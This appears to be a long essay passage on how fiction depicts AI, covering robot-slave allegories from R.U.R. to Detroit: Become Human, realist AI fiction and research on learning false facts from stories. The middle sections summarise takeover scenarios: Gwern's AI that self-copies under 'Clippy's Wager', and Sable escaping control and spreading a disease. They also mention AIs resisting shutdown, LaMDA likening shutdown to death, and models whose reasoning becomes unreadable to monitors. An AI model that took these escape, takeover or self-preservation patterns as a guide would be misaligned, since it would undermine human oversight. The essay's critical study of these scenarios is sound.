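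Writers have solved such problems before. Craig Mazin's series *Chernobyl* (2019) invents one scientist to represent the many who investigated the disaster, and it puts the chemist Valery Legasov at a trial he didn't attend. *Spotlight* (2015) keeps much closer to the slow pace of real events, and its suspense comes from reporters trying to find out what the Catholic Church in Boston knew about abusive priests. The Medicare case would suit that approach better than a chase, because the mystery is who knew what and when.

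The incident isn't a case of gradual disempowerment, because no one lost control of Australia. But one detail resembles a warning by Kulveit and colleagues that people who want to check the work of AI systems may have to rely on more AI. According to Information Age, by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search for misbehaviour in about 50 petabytes of records, more than any human staff could read.

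The situation has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training tests, and Kwon told the hearing that the company had reported a later intrusion in New South Wales within 48 hours. The Australian government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

The released messages do contain one deadline. On 18 September, three months after the breach, an employee in the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the portal, read that OpenAI planned to publish some of its incidents within six working days. The employee asked the agency's head of information security whether this breach was one of them. He replied that he would contact OpenAI, and later said he would seek its agreement to publish nothing until both sides were ready.

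## Artificial beings as stand-ins for slaves, workers and outsiders

Many writers who invent artificial beings are mainly writing about people. Karel Čapek did this in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that introduced the word "robot", which he wrote in 1920 and which opened in Prague the next January. According to Seton Hill University's web page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, his brother Josef coined the word from *robota*, which means drudgery or servitude. *Robota* was also the name for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords until the Austrian Empire abolished it in 1848.

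### The first robot revolt

Rossum's factory makes its robots from artificial flesh, and the best of them pass for human. Their designer kept what a worker needs and left out the rest, such as the wish to play the piano or go for a walk. A robot costs 150 dollars and does the work of two and a half people. To convince a visitor that his typist Sulla is a robot, the general manager, Harry Domin, orders another robot to have her cut open, and Sulla doesn't mind.

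The visitor, Helena Glory, has come to free the robots and finds that they don't want anything, including freedom. She marries Domin and later persuades Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, to make a few hundred robots more like people, hoping they will understand people and not hate them. One of these, Radius, says he wants to be master over people. He leads a revolt in which the robots kill everyone on Earth except Alquist, the factory's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

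Čapek traces the robots' hatred to their human qualities. The original robots can't resent anything, but Radius can because Gall has made him more human. When Helena explains what she had hoped for, Domin answers, "Nobody can hate man more than man." A year after the massacre, Radius defends it to Alquist by telling him to read history.

Busman, the business manager, has another explanation. He points out that Gall altered only about one robot in a million, and he blames the number of robots and the customers who kept ordering more. By then people had armed the robots against workers who were smashing them, and governments had used them as soldiers in many wars. Universities had petitioned for limits on production, but shareholders, generals and manufacturers all wanted more. This part of the plot doesn't depend on hatred, and it resembles the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues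 describe. It also means that the robots represent both exploited workers and the machines that put workers out of a job.

Čapek explained several times what he had meant. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes him telling the *Saturday Review* that the product of the human brain "has escaped the control of human hands", so the dangers of science were part of his subject. But he also told the magazine that he was much more interested in men than in robots. In 1935, after reading about a Moscow film with mechanical robots, he objected in a newspaper column, translated in *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. Although the robots in his play revolt, he had imagined them as a new kind of living matter, and he was horrified by the idea that love or rebellion could ever awaken in cogwheels.

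### How the allegory works

In an allegory, the characters and events of one story stand for those of another situation. A writer who wants an audience to think about slavery can put a robot in the slave's place and its manufacturer in the slaveholder's. The robot then has to suffer, know that it is suffering, and want something that its owner withholds, because otherwise the owner does it no wrong. A robot with these grievances revolts for the same reasons that people do. The writer can work all this out without considering how anyone would build such a machine.

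Philip K. Dick and Ridley Scott gave the same androids different natures because they were comparing them with different people, not because they disagreed about engineering. In Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the androids lack empathy. Dick said he got the idea from reading the diaries of SS men, so his androids stand for the persecutors. Scott's film of the book, *Blade Runner* (1982), calls them replicants and makes them the victims. A corporation builds them as slave labour for colonies in space and limits their lives to four years. Six replicants escape to Earth, and their leader, Roy Batty, kills the head of the corporation after asking him in vain for a longer life. He then spares Deckard, the policeman who is hunting him, and tells him that being a slave means living in fear.

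Some critics compare *Blade Runner* to particular events, as TRT World does when it likens the replicants' revolt to the Haitian Revolution of 1791 and a revolt of Muslim slaves in Bahia, Brazil. Others draw lessons about AI from the film. In WFAE's *4 films that show how humans can fortify* (2026), the management scholars Murugan Anandarajan and Claire Simmers conclude that fairness matters as well as efficiency, and they compare the replicants' violence to the public backlash when AI threatens people's jobs. Their advice is sensible, but the comparison reverses the roles of humans and artificial workers, since the replicants are artificial workers whom people mistreat, while the backlash comes from people whom artificial workers may replace.

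*Detroit: Become Human* (2018), a video game from the French studio Quantic Dream, borrows more openly. In the Detroit of 2038, androids clean houses, look after children and travel in a separate compartment at the back of the bus. Cruelty can shock an android into breaking its programming. The player controls three androids and decides whether one of them, Markus, leads an uprising through peaceful marches or by force. A sympathetic woman helps fugitives towards the Canadian border, much as the Underground Railroad helped people escape from slavery. David Cage, the game's director, told the website Kotaku that his story was simply about androids who want to be free, but the segregated bus and the escape to Canada come from American history. Markus can free other androids with a touch, and they then join him. The game spends little time on whether any of them might have preferred its old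 life.

### Slaves before robots

Writers imagined artificial slaves long before anyone could build useful ones. *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (LaGrandeur, 2013) traces them back to Aristotle, who thought how much better life would be if looms and musical instruments could work by themselves. LaGrandeur also studies Renaissance stories of artificial servants and argues that people want such servants to exceed their natural limits, but that the servants' power then threatens the control their masters were seeking. If he is right, the fear of losing control of an artificial servant is much older than computers, and it probably owes something to masters' experience of human servants. The fear may still be justified for computers, but it didn't begin with evidence about them.

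Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* discusses *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels. Leah Henrickson, reviewing the book that contains it in Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, quotes Dihal as concluding that the uprising story "is not about the technology itself" but reflects older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools. Dihal also argues that intelligent machines might be justified in breaking free, as human slaves were. That claim is about real machines, so it requires some reason to think that servitude would harm them, and stories about human slavery can't provide one.

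Other scholars connect the robot with race. Louis Chude-Sokei argues in *The Sound of Culture* (2016) that Western ideas about Black people and about machines developed together, so that people described each in terms of the other. One of his examples is Joice Heth, an elderly enslaved woman whom the showman P. T. Barnum exhibited in 1835. When ticket sales fell, Barnum spread a rumour that she was an automaton. Gregory Jerome Hampton argues in *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015) that American culture has given the robot the slave's role, and that the history of slavery therefore shows how Americans are likely to treat robots.

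Companies provide some of the best evidence for Hampton's view. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, writes that Americans turned Čapek's rebel into "a tamed electro-mechanical slave". In 1930 the manufacturer Westinghouse built a robot in the form of a Black farm worker, named it Rastus after a racist stereotype, and had it sit still in demonstrations while someone shot an apple off its head. By contrast, the Detroit duo Cybotron celebrates a machine takeover in its 1983 track "Clear", which Mudede (2024) discusses in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*.

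In *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014), Despina Kakoudaki finds four elements that recur over centuries of stories about artificial people: an artificial birth, a mechanical body, enslavement, and the use of artificiality to ask what a self is. She argues that such stories use a non-human figure to explore who counts as human, a question that has often been fought over in law and politics. These elements persisted as technology changed, so the stories were probably not following the technology closely.

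### Does calling it a metaphor excuse the fiction?

The political scientist Isabella Hermann argues in "Artificial intelligence in fiction" (*AI and Society*) that science fiction presents dramas to a human audience rather than assessing technology. Writers therefore make their AIs humanlike or independent regardless of what real systems can do, and in her view we should understand these AIs mainly as metaphors for human and political problems. She thinks that people who take them literally get a false picture of the technology and overlook the harm that governments and companies do with it, such as surveillance and discrimination.

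In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Hermann interprets *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated society. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she says that Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* represent fears of oppressive governments that nobody can oppose. She notes that the 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced Aldous Huxley's human world government with an AI called Indra, and she suspects that anyone who filmed Franz Kafka's *The Trial* today would turn its faceless court into an AI.

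Hermann's examples suggest a rough test. If a writer could replace the AI with people and keep the plot, the AI's character is probably not a claim about AI. Most of *Blade Runner* would still work if the replicants were human slaves. So would the massacre in *R.U.R.*, but not the collapse in the price of bread or the end of human births, which depend on labour that factories can produce without limit. The plot of *Her* would not work with a human lover, who could not hold 8,316 other conversations at once.

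Hermann's argument is a good reason not to fault many stories as bad predictions, but it is also a further reason not to use them as forecasts. Readers don't judge George Orwell's *Animal Farm* by its accuracy about pigs, so they shouldn't cite it as evidence about pigs. A writer whose subject is slavery will give the machine a slave's resentment whether or not the writer expects real machines to feel any. Radius's resentment is therefore almost no evidence of Čapek's view of machines, and his 1935 column shows that he thought resentful machines were absurd.

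Orwell's readers know what real pigs are like, so they aren't in danger of taking him literally, whereas most people had seen several robot revolts before they used a capable AI. Some readers choose the literal meaning. In Robot100, Susan Stepney says that she won't discuss whether Čapek's robots are metaphors and will treat them as physical robots, which is a fair way to examine how well he built his imaginary world. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that AI stories are often about racism, slavery or labour, but also values them for letting the public consider whether a feared scenario is plausible. One story can do both, but a machine's resentment is a poor guide to plausibility if the author included it to write about racism, slavery or labour.

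Hermann's argument applies to fiction and is easy to stretch too far. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, writes of the "fictional origins" of the idea that AI threatens human existence. Even if the idea began in fiction, that wouldn't settle whether it is true. A theory about slave allegories can't explain away Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, because the machine is not anyone's slave and has no grievance. Hermann leaves open whether recent warnings about extinction are more than marketing and a distraction from problems such as privacy and labour conditions.

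### What people bring from the allegory to real debates

Allegories of slavery lead people to expect that a mistreated AI would resent its owners. Petersen says in *Designing People to Serve* that fiction about robots combines the fantasy of intelligent servants with guilt about a new form of slavery, which often appears as fear of an uprising. People rebelled against slavery because it frustrated needs they already had, such as safety, rest and family. A machine as intelligent as a person may not have these needs, so it might not rebel, although the usual argument is that it would because people did. Some critics find this resentment even in HAL. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* describes his horror at being "intelligent property", although his wish to finish his mission is enough to explain why he resists.

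Expecting resentment can also make people feel too safe. An AI could refuse to be switched off just because it can't finish its task while it is off. Someone who thinks an AI will rebel only if people are cruel to it may miss this and conclude that a cheerful, well-treated one is harmless.

A related assumption is that any thinking machine would naturally want freedom, but not all science fiction shares it. SF Encyclopedia describes Poul Anderson's "The Master Key" (1964) and Lloyd Biggle Jr's *The World Menders* (1971), in which apparent slaves on other planets turn out to be intelligent domestic animals who would be worse off if freed. These stories are uncomfortable to read because slaveholders said the same about the people they enslaved. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. The managers in *R.U.R.* similarly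 treat a robot's defiance as a mechanical fault called "Robot's Cramp".

Cartwright was wrong about people, but a designer can influence what a machine wants. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be acceptable to create artificial people who enjoy serving us. Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980) shows why many readers recoil from this idea. In the novel, farmers have bred a cow-like animal that wants to be eaten and recommends its own shoulder to diners. If the animal is sincere, eating it doesn't go against its wishes, so the objection has to be to the farmers who bred it to want this.

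The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) argues that nobody should own a being to whom we have moral duties, and that intelligence alone doesn't create these duties. Since manufacturers will own whatever they make, she concludes that they shouldn't make beings to whom we would have such duties. The title of her earlier chapter, "Robots Should Be Slaves", suggests the opposite to anyone who thinks of a slave as a person.

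In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the *Washington Post* that he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In a conversation with it, he had compared robots under Asimov's Third Law to slaves. The law tells robots to protect themselves unless this conflicts with obeying or protecting people. According to the newspaper, LaMDA asked him how a butler differed from a slave. When Lemoine said that a butler gets paid, LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. In another conversation, it said that being turned off would be like death. Neither answer is good evidence of what LaMDA wanted, if it wanted anything, because language models learn from human writing how such conversations usually go.

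In November 2025 Anthropic said it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models and interview them before retiring them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked the company to do more for users who had become attached to the model. In Blade Runner, by contrast, the replicant Roy Batty demands more life. But developers train models how to talk about themselves, so a calm answer doesn't prove that a model has no interests.

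The allegory also encourages people to assume that an AI deserving moral concern would resemble an oppressed person. In *R.U.R.*, Gall examines the robot Radius by pricking his hand, threatening him with death and listening to his heart. At the end, Alquist tests two robots, Primus and Helena, by threatening to dissect one of them. Each offers to die in the other's place, and because they behave like humans in love, Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

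Philosophers sometimes begin from a similar case. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza consider AIs that are like people in intellect and emotion, including the capacity for joy and suffering. This is a reasonable place to start, since the case for rights is strongest for such AIs. But it offers little guidance on systems that might be harmed in ways no person could be, or that cannot describe their condition. People could overlook such a system while protecting a chatbot that pleads persuasively but has no feelings. LaGrandeur (2014), in *Ancient Definitions of Personhood*, finds that historical definitions of a person have mostly followed Aristotle's ideas about who deserved to be a slave, so even the categories in this debate come partly from slavery. Animals may be a better comparison, because many people think a fish's pain matters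 without expecting the fish to demand its freedom.

Lawmakers have also drawn on these stories. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that opens by mentioning Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robot, among others. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays when a robot causes damage rather than to free robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because they thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots.

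### What the stories get right about owners

Defenders of these stories can concede that the machines are unrealistic and still argue that the owners are realistic. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Gall makes the robots feel pain so that they will stop damaging themselves at work, and when Helena asks why nobody gives them souls, Busman answers that it would raise the cost of production. After the first news of a revolt, Domin plans separate factories that will make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another instead of people. Slaveholders and colonial governments also set groups of the people they controlled against one another, so Čapek had historical examples to draw on.

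The defence is sound, and it fits Hampton's argument that the history of slavery helps to predict how people will treat robots. Companies that sell AI have a financial reason to deny that their systems have interests, whether or not the systems have any. That is a reason for outside researchers to study the question, but it isn't evidence that any present system can suffer. Not all owners behave like Domin, either. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. This cost the company little, so it doesn't show what an AI developer would do if respecting a model's interests were expensive.

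The same suspicion of people who sell cheap labour applies when the workers are the humans behind AI. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of its chatbot's answers.

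## Writers who try to depict AI realistically, and the filters they keep

The German novelist Karl Olsberg had a national bestseller in 2007 with *Das System*, about an AI that escapes human control. In *VIRTUA*, a post about a later novel, he admits that at the time he "had no idea how an AI could really get out of control." He has since tried to write more realistically, as have several other authors, some of them AI researchers. Unlike Čapek, they are interested mainly in the machine, and they know the conventions that stories about it usually follow.

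### A lecturer with no character

Stanisław Lem published part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the whole book in 1981. It has almost no plot. Lem presents it as a set of documents about a supercomputer that the US military builds to plan wars. As Golem's intelligence grows, it decides that military strategy is illogical, loses interest, and lectures scientists on evolution and itself. According to the book's instructions for visitors, reproduced on Lem.pl, Golem has "neither personality nor character in any sense intuitively comprehensible to us", though it may behave as if it has both.

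In *Lem at Amazon*, Lem explains that while writing *Golem XIV* he came to think a mind could exist without a personality. Golem therefore sees imitating any particular character as a constraint on its thinking. The documentary form suits this idea because readers of official papers don't expect a hero or a fight. Lem also has an answer to Vinge's "opaque wall". Golem pauses its own development so that it can still talk to people, while a more advanced machine, Honest Annie, leaves them alone. By the afterword, Golem has stopped speaking too, and nobody knows why.

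Lem still had to write the lectures. He says that many of Golem's opinions about humanity's accidental origin are his own, "only expressed with more emphasis and pathos", although he rejects Golem's view that human emotions are redundant. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the lectures about Lem's view of evolution, but very little about what a superintelligence would think.

An AI narrates Max Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016). Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The narrator, Face, is one of several minds that share a robot called Socrates. Face wants people to know and admire it, while other minds want knowledge or safety, and the minds bargain over what the robot does.

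A first-person narrator can deceive every other character and still be honest with the reader. Face can tell the reader that it is being kind to someone to win their good opinion, which a film would have to convey through a later betrayal. Harms keeps the robot body, though, and gives each mind one easily remembered desire. This helps readers keep track of a large cast, but the goals of real models don't divide up so neatly.

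### Slow growth and no villain

In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains "digients", software creatures that a company sells as pets in a virtual world. The company closes, but Ana and a few other owners go on raising their digients for years. Then the virtual world becomes obsolete, and the owners need money to move the digients to a new one. One firm offers to pay if it can sell copies of them as sexual partners. Chiang keeps two of the usual conventions by giving the digients animal or robot bodies and childlike affections. But the story has no war, takeover or deadline for saving the world, and its conflict over money, consent and neglect doesn't require a villain.

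Chiang makes Ana's care matter by supposing that an artificial mind needs as much time and attention as a child. Ana concludes that giving a digient the common sense a person acquires in twenty years will take twenty years. Since 2010, developers have found something of a shortcut by training language models for months on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, which gives the models a fair amount of common sense. Chiang could reply that the models borrow the experience of the people who wrote the text. Even so, a story can avoid robot wars and lone heroes and still be wrong about how people would build an AI.

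In *Crystal Nights*, Egan (2008) imagines a much faster method. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, has a processor powerful enough to evolve intelligent beings in a simulated world. The beings, called Phites, are crab-like and can rearrange their own bodies. Cliff starves them to encourage cleverness and wipes out the lineages he doesn't want. When software that translates their conversations lists "grief" as a topic, he decides they are conscious and makes them immortal. He also stops them from having children because the processor has no room for more.

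The Phites learn to improve their own brains, and the improved ones start using a language that the software can't translate. Cliff freezes the simulation and hires a dozen more linguists. After six months they have made no progress, but he restarts it because his competitors are catching up. He relies on unimproved Phites to pass on what the others are saying. This may be the most realistic part of the story. AI companies now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write down, and researchers worry that further training could make it unreadable. Cliff also loses the ability to monitor the improved Phites directly, even though none of them attacks him.

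Egan can give the Phites grief and a wish for children without making the pulp artist's mistake, because they evolved under pressures like those on animals. But he still needs a rich man, Cliff, in charge of everything and a single Phite, Primo, for Cliff to argue with. The ending is familiar too. A review collected in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) remarks that everyone has read *Frankenstein* and knows what happens to unethical creators, and that readers can't help cheering when the Phites "forge their own destiny". Readers want to see Cliff punished, but real developers who behave like him might go unpunished.

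### Stories in which everyone dies

Some writers drop the convention that humans win. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern set out to describe a sudden takeover using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger, and linked many of the story's steps to published papers. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook restarts a tedious experiment because a reviewer wants error bars. The resulting system has read about imaginary AIs that turn the world into paperclips. It reasons that it is probably not one of them, but that if it were, taking over the world would earn it an almost infinite reward, so even a tiny chance makes a takeover look worthwhile. It copies itself across the internet, and the story ends with everyone dead.

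A reader named this motive "Clippy's Wager", after Pascal's argument for believing in God. It involves no fear or resentment, and it cleverly makes stories about AI a cause of the disaster. Real developers would try to prevent it by limiting rewards or testing for such reasoning, but the plot requires them to fail.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, put a takeover story into their non-fiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on difficult math problems. Sable works out that it could do more if it were free of the company's control. It copies itself onto outside computers, obtains money, and finds people to work for it. It later spreads a disease that makes humanity depend on AI for treatments, which gives it time to grow strong enough to do without people. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible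 route. They compare a takeover to losing to a chess program, where the result is easier to predict than the moves, so their case doesn't depend on Sable's particular plan.

Both stories have a named AI that operates through many copies. Sable's copies cooperate smoothly, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Copies of a more capable model might cooperate better, but a thousand copies are also easier to write about if they behave as one character.

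### A thriller with an obedient machine

Harms's *Red Heart* (2025) is much more conventional. Chen Bai, a CIA spy, joins a secret Chinese laboratory and finds Yunna, the first AI with humanlike general abilities. Yunna's motive is unusual. She is corrigible, which Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* explains as staying obedient to new human instructions even with superhuman power. She wants the person she answers to, her "principal", to be able to understand and change her. When Bai says something embarrassing and asks her not to pass it on, she tells him she will report both the remark and his request to hide it. A human friend would hardly ever do this, so Harms gets a tense scene from a motive no human character would have.

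Harms also studies corrigibility in his research. When he gave an interview in October 2025, essentially no one had tested his version of the idea by training a model. His readers therefore get a vivid impression of corrigibility at work that has essentially no experimental support.

Reviewers liked the novel's restraint. Bayesian Investor's review, *Red Heart* (2025), notes that Yunna's abilities make no sudden leap, although the characters talk as if they are in an urgent race. It adds that Bai sometimes resembles a mild James Bond, mostly by accident, and that a good outcome depends on a lot of luck. It concludes that Harms "mostly prioritizes a good story over serious analysis".

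Lunt, in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, finds Harms's novel *Red Heart* more believable than the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. Lunt expects ordinary readers to take the danger more seriously because Harms avoids bioweapons, boiling oceans and an AI clever enough to control minds. He adds that Yunna, the novel's AI, seems like a difficult enemy the hero could in theory defeat.

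A commenter replied that a real superintelligence would be beatable only in the sense that he could in theory beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, or that Cuba could conquer the United States. Lunt said he probably agreed. If they are right, the novel is convincing partly because of a convention that would be false of a superintelligence, though it may be accurate for Yunna, who is only close to superhuman.

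| Work | Human motives | Beatable opponent | Single character | Body | Sudden clock | Human hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Golem XIV* | Only curiosity | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Crystal Nights" | Yes, because the Phites evolved | No | Many, with one spokesman | Simulated | Partly | No, the human lead does the harm |
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | Yes, childlike | No opponent | Several, with names | Yes | No | Yes |
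| "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | No | No | One name, many copies | No | Yes | No |
| *Crystal Society* | Partly | At first | Several in one robot | Yes | No | No, an AI narrates |
| *Red Heart* | No | Yes | Yes | Barely | No | Yes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No | No | One name, many copies | Mostly no | Partly | No |

All seven works give at least one artificial being a name and a part to play, so this seems to be the hardest convention to drop. The human hero is easier to drop in a short story, a set of invented documents or a chapter of non-fiction than in a long thriller. Only *Red Heart* has both a human hero and a beatable AI. These seven works were chosen because they are unusual, so they can't show how common these patterns are.

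### What realism doesn't remove

Even the most careful of these writers has to choose one line of events. Gwern's AI takes over through one sequence of steps, and Sable makes one plan. Harms says a novelist can reduce the problem by drawing attention to an uncertain point, so that readers think about it before they learn what happens. This helps readers notice that other outcomes were possible, even though the novel has only one.

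The story must also make sense to its readers. Bayesian Investor wanted to see the evidence behind the urgency in *Red Heart*, but accepted that realistic evidence might be too subtle for readers to understand and didn't want Harms to invent obvious breakthroughs. Gwern took the risk of confusing readers, and one who knew many of the linked papers read the opening several times and still couldn't work out how the AI was supposed to be built.

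Many realist writers also want to convince people of something about AI, and this acts as a filter that commercial films mostly lack. Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares all work at an institute that warns about superintelligence, and Wilbin reports that Harms largely agrees with the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An author who wants to warn people has little reason to finish a story in which developers notice the problem and fix it. Olsberg's planned project to write "realistic and detailed failure stories" excludes successes by design.

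Readers can apply this filter too. *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms* praises him for avoiding both utopia and extinction "without undermining the main messages around AI risk". The novel's publicity on NetGalley, a site that offers books to reviewers, includes praise from alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They are well qualified to judge its technical content but may also be unusually pleased to see their concerns in a novel.

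This doesn't make the authors dishonest, since people often write in favour of what they believe. But readers can infer less from a bleak ending in these works than from one in a Hollywood film, where the author has kept it despite a filter that favours happy endings. A story written as a warning has the opposite filter, which requires a bleak ending. Companies have a similar reason to publish cheerful stories about their own products, and readers should discount those too.

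### The argument over Klurl and Trapaucius

In October 2025 Yudkowsky published a 23,000-word dialogue between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names imitate those of the inventors Trurl and Klapaucius in Lem's *The Cyberiad*. He described it as non-fiction framed as a fictional dialogue. The narrator apologises for translating the robots' conversation into English, since they don't communicate in sequences of words.

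Trapaucius has seeded a distant planet with simple life. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, some of the "fleshlings" were making stone axes and bows. Klurl fears they have become dangerous, and the two set off to check. Trapaucius insists that the fleshlings could never build a nuclear weapon, because their hands would tear apart if they tried to spin a centrifuge fast enough to enrich uranium, and their bodies produce too little energy to power one. Klurl answers that a clever creature would build stronger hands and find another source of energy. They also debate whether the fleshlings will turn out "korrigible", meaning obedient to their makers. When they arrive, they find present-day Earth.

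In the allegory, Trapaucius stands for people who expect AI to remain weak or obedient, and the reader knows from the start that he is wrong about humans. Some readers objected that Yudkowsky was doing what he had criticised in 2007. One critic complained that Klurl is right by coincidence, because he suggests specific possibilities that the robots have little reason to expect, and they turn out to be true because Yudkowsky took them from our world. The critic argued that the dialogue form leads readers to treat events as illustrations of the arguments, and so to give Klurl's reasoning credit it doesn't deserve. In the critic's parody, two characters argue about the next output of a random number generator. One predicts a particular number for no good reason, wins because the author makes that number come up, and then lectures the other on his poor reasoning.

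A defender replied that Klurl doesn't predict what the robots will find, but says only that Trapaucius shouldn't rule it out, and several times admits that Trapaucius's arguments have some merit. The defender added that taking examples from real life is perhaps the only way to avoid fictional evidence, because readers know that such things can happen. The critic answered with a story about someone who prays and then wins the lottery. Both events happen in real life, but combining them in a story doesn't show that prayer works.

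The defender's test was whether a story's outcome is reasonably typical. The prayer story is unfair because most people who pray for a lottery win don't get one. A story about someone who can't build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because that often happens. The test relies on knowing how often things happen in the real world. We know this roughly for woodworking classes, but nobody knows it for superintelligence, so people who already disagree about AI will also disagree about which stories are fair.

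Both of them are partly right, because the dialogue contains two kinds of argument. Trapaucius claims that something is impossible, and a single real case is enough to refute that. Creatures who once made stone axes did go on to build nuclear weapons, so it doesn't matter that Yudkowsky picked this example because it suited him. The same fact refutes the claim that beings with weak bodies can never gain great power.

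But Earth is only one example, so it can't show how often something happens. Another reader pointed out that if someone seeded many planets with simple life, perhaps very few would produce a technological civilisation. We know about ours because we belong to it. Earth also can't show that an AI will disobey its makers, since humans didn't come from a process that trained them to be useful to anyone. A reader who finishes the dialogue feeling that Klurl was probably right has drawn a stronger conclusion than the plot supports.

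### Better evidence, or only more persuasive?

Harms discusses the risk of misleading people more openly than most novelists do. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, written under the name Raelifin, he lists reasons why fiction can persuade better than non-fiction. One is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed claim more probable than a general one that includes it. Another is that a novelist can settle a disputed question, such as whether some language models really seek power or are only playing a role, by making one answer a fact of the plot. Harms calls most of these advantages "dual-use", meaning they work as well for falsehoods as for truths. He once assured someone at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World, a false claim he had read in a science-fiction novel.

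Research can make a detailed story more accurate by making its individual steps more likely to work. Suppose a takeover story has twenty independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working as the author describes. The chance that they all work is about 1 percent. If the author studies the subject and replaces them with steps that have a 90 percent chance, the figure rises to about 12 percent. The second story is about ten times as likely to come true, but it still probably won't. The danger can be more probable than any one story about it, because an AI that fails at one step may find another way.

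How realistic a story feels is a poor guide to this improvement. One of Gwern's readers wrote that the number of links caused "mild existential terror", and was impressed that they all seemed to show the plan was feasible. Another reader checked the link for a claim that a neural network could learn to search through possible moves by itself. It led to MuZero, a game-playing program whose designers built the search into it. A third reader defended the link, arguing that MuZero's designers train its network to predict the results of the search, so the network may learn to do some searching internally. The second replied that this made the claim possible but didn't show it was true.

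Someone else accused Gwern of a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making more arguments than anyone can answer. Others thought this unfair, since the links support the steps of a single argument. One of the defenders, Rob Bensinger, wrote an example of the criticism he would have respected, in which a critic checks several links and says what is wrong with each. The imagined critic adds that if the story's realism depended on details that couldn't survive such checks, it would be "a dishonest magic trick".

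Most of a realistic story's value as evidence comes from experts checking its steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author who allows only known techniques can write an AI takeover that impresses most readers 90 percent of the time if such a takeover is possible and 75 percent if it isn't, because few readers will notice the missing step. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so being impressed should raise an undecided reader's confidence that such a takeover is possible from 50 to only about 55 percent. Suppose experts then examine every step, and the story passes 60 percent of the time if such a takeover is possible and 10 percent if it isn't. The ratio is 6, so a story that passes should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to about 86 percent.

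By this standard, Gwern's story is more useful than Lem's lectures or Harms's spy plot, because he tied the steps in his story to papers that readers could look up. The dispute about MuZero is a point in his favour, since nobody could have had a similar argument about Skynet. But the best evidence would include failed attempts. Participants in a project like Olsberg's could record every scenario they start, including those in which an expert finds a flaw and those in which the developers catch the problem in time. Researchers who write stories about AI have a reason to keep such a list, unlike film studios.

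## What people and language models learn from the stories

Harms's mistake about who owns Disney World is only an anecdote, but the case against relying on fiction assumes that audiences in general take beliefs from stories they know are made up. If they don't, an unrealistic AI makes a film less accurate without misleading its viewers. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this assumption on people. In 2026, two groups of AI researchers tested a version of it on language models, whose training text includes novels, reviews and plot summaries.

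### False facts in short stories

The clearest results come from research unrelated to AI. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that mentioned claims about the real world, some of them false. To invent an example, a character might remark that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On a general-knowledge test soon afterwards, people were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was true or false. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. A week later, the effect was strongest for questions that people had also answered in the first session.

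The readers knew that they were using the stories to answer questions. But reading a story also made them more likely to believe that they had known the answer before the experiment, even when it was a false answer that people rarely gave unless they had read it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to discount fiction by returning to the view they held before it influenced them, because they need to know which of their beliefs came from fiction, and some of these readers were wrong about that.

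Warning readers about errors in a story does little to stop them from relying on it. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who were warned about errors in the stories relied on the stories no less than students who weren't. In another experiment, some of the warned students read stories written for sixth-graders, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes, but this didn't help either. Students relied on the stories less, but still to some extent, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error.

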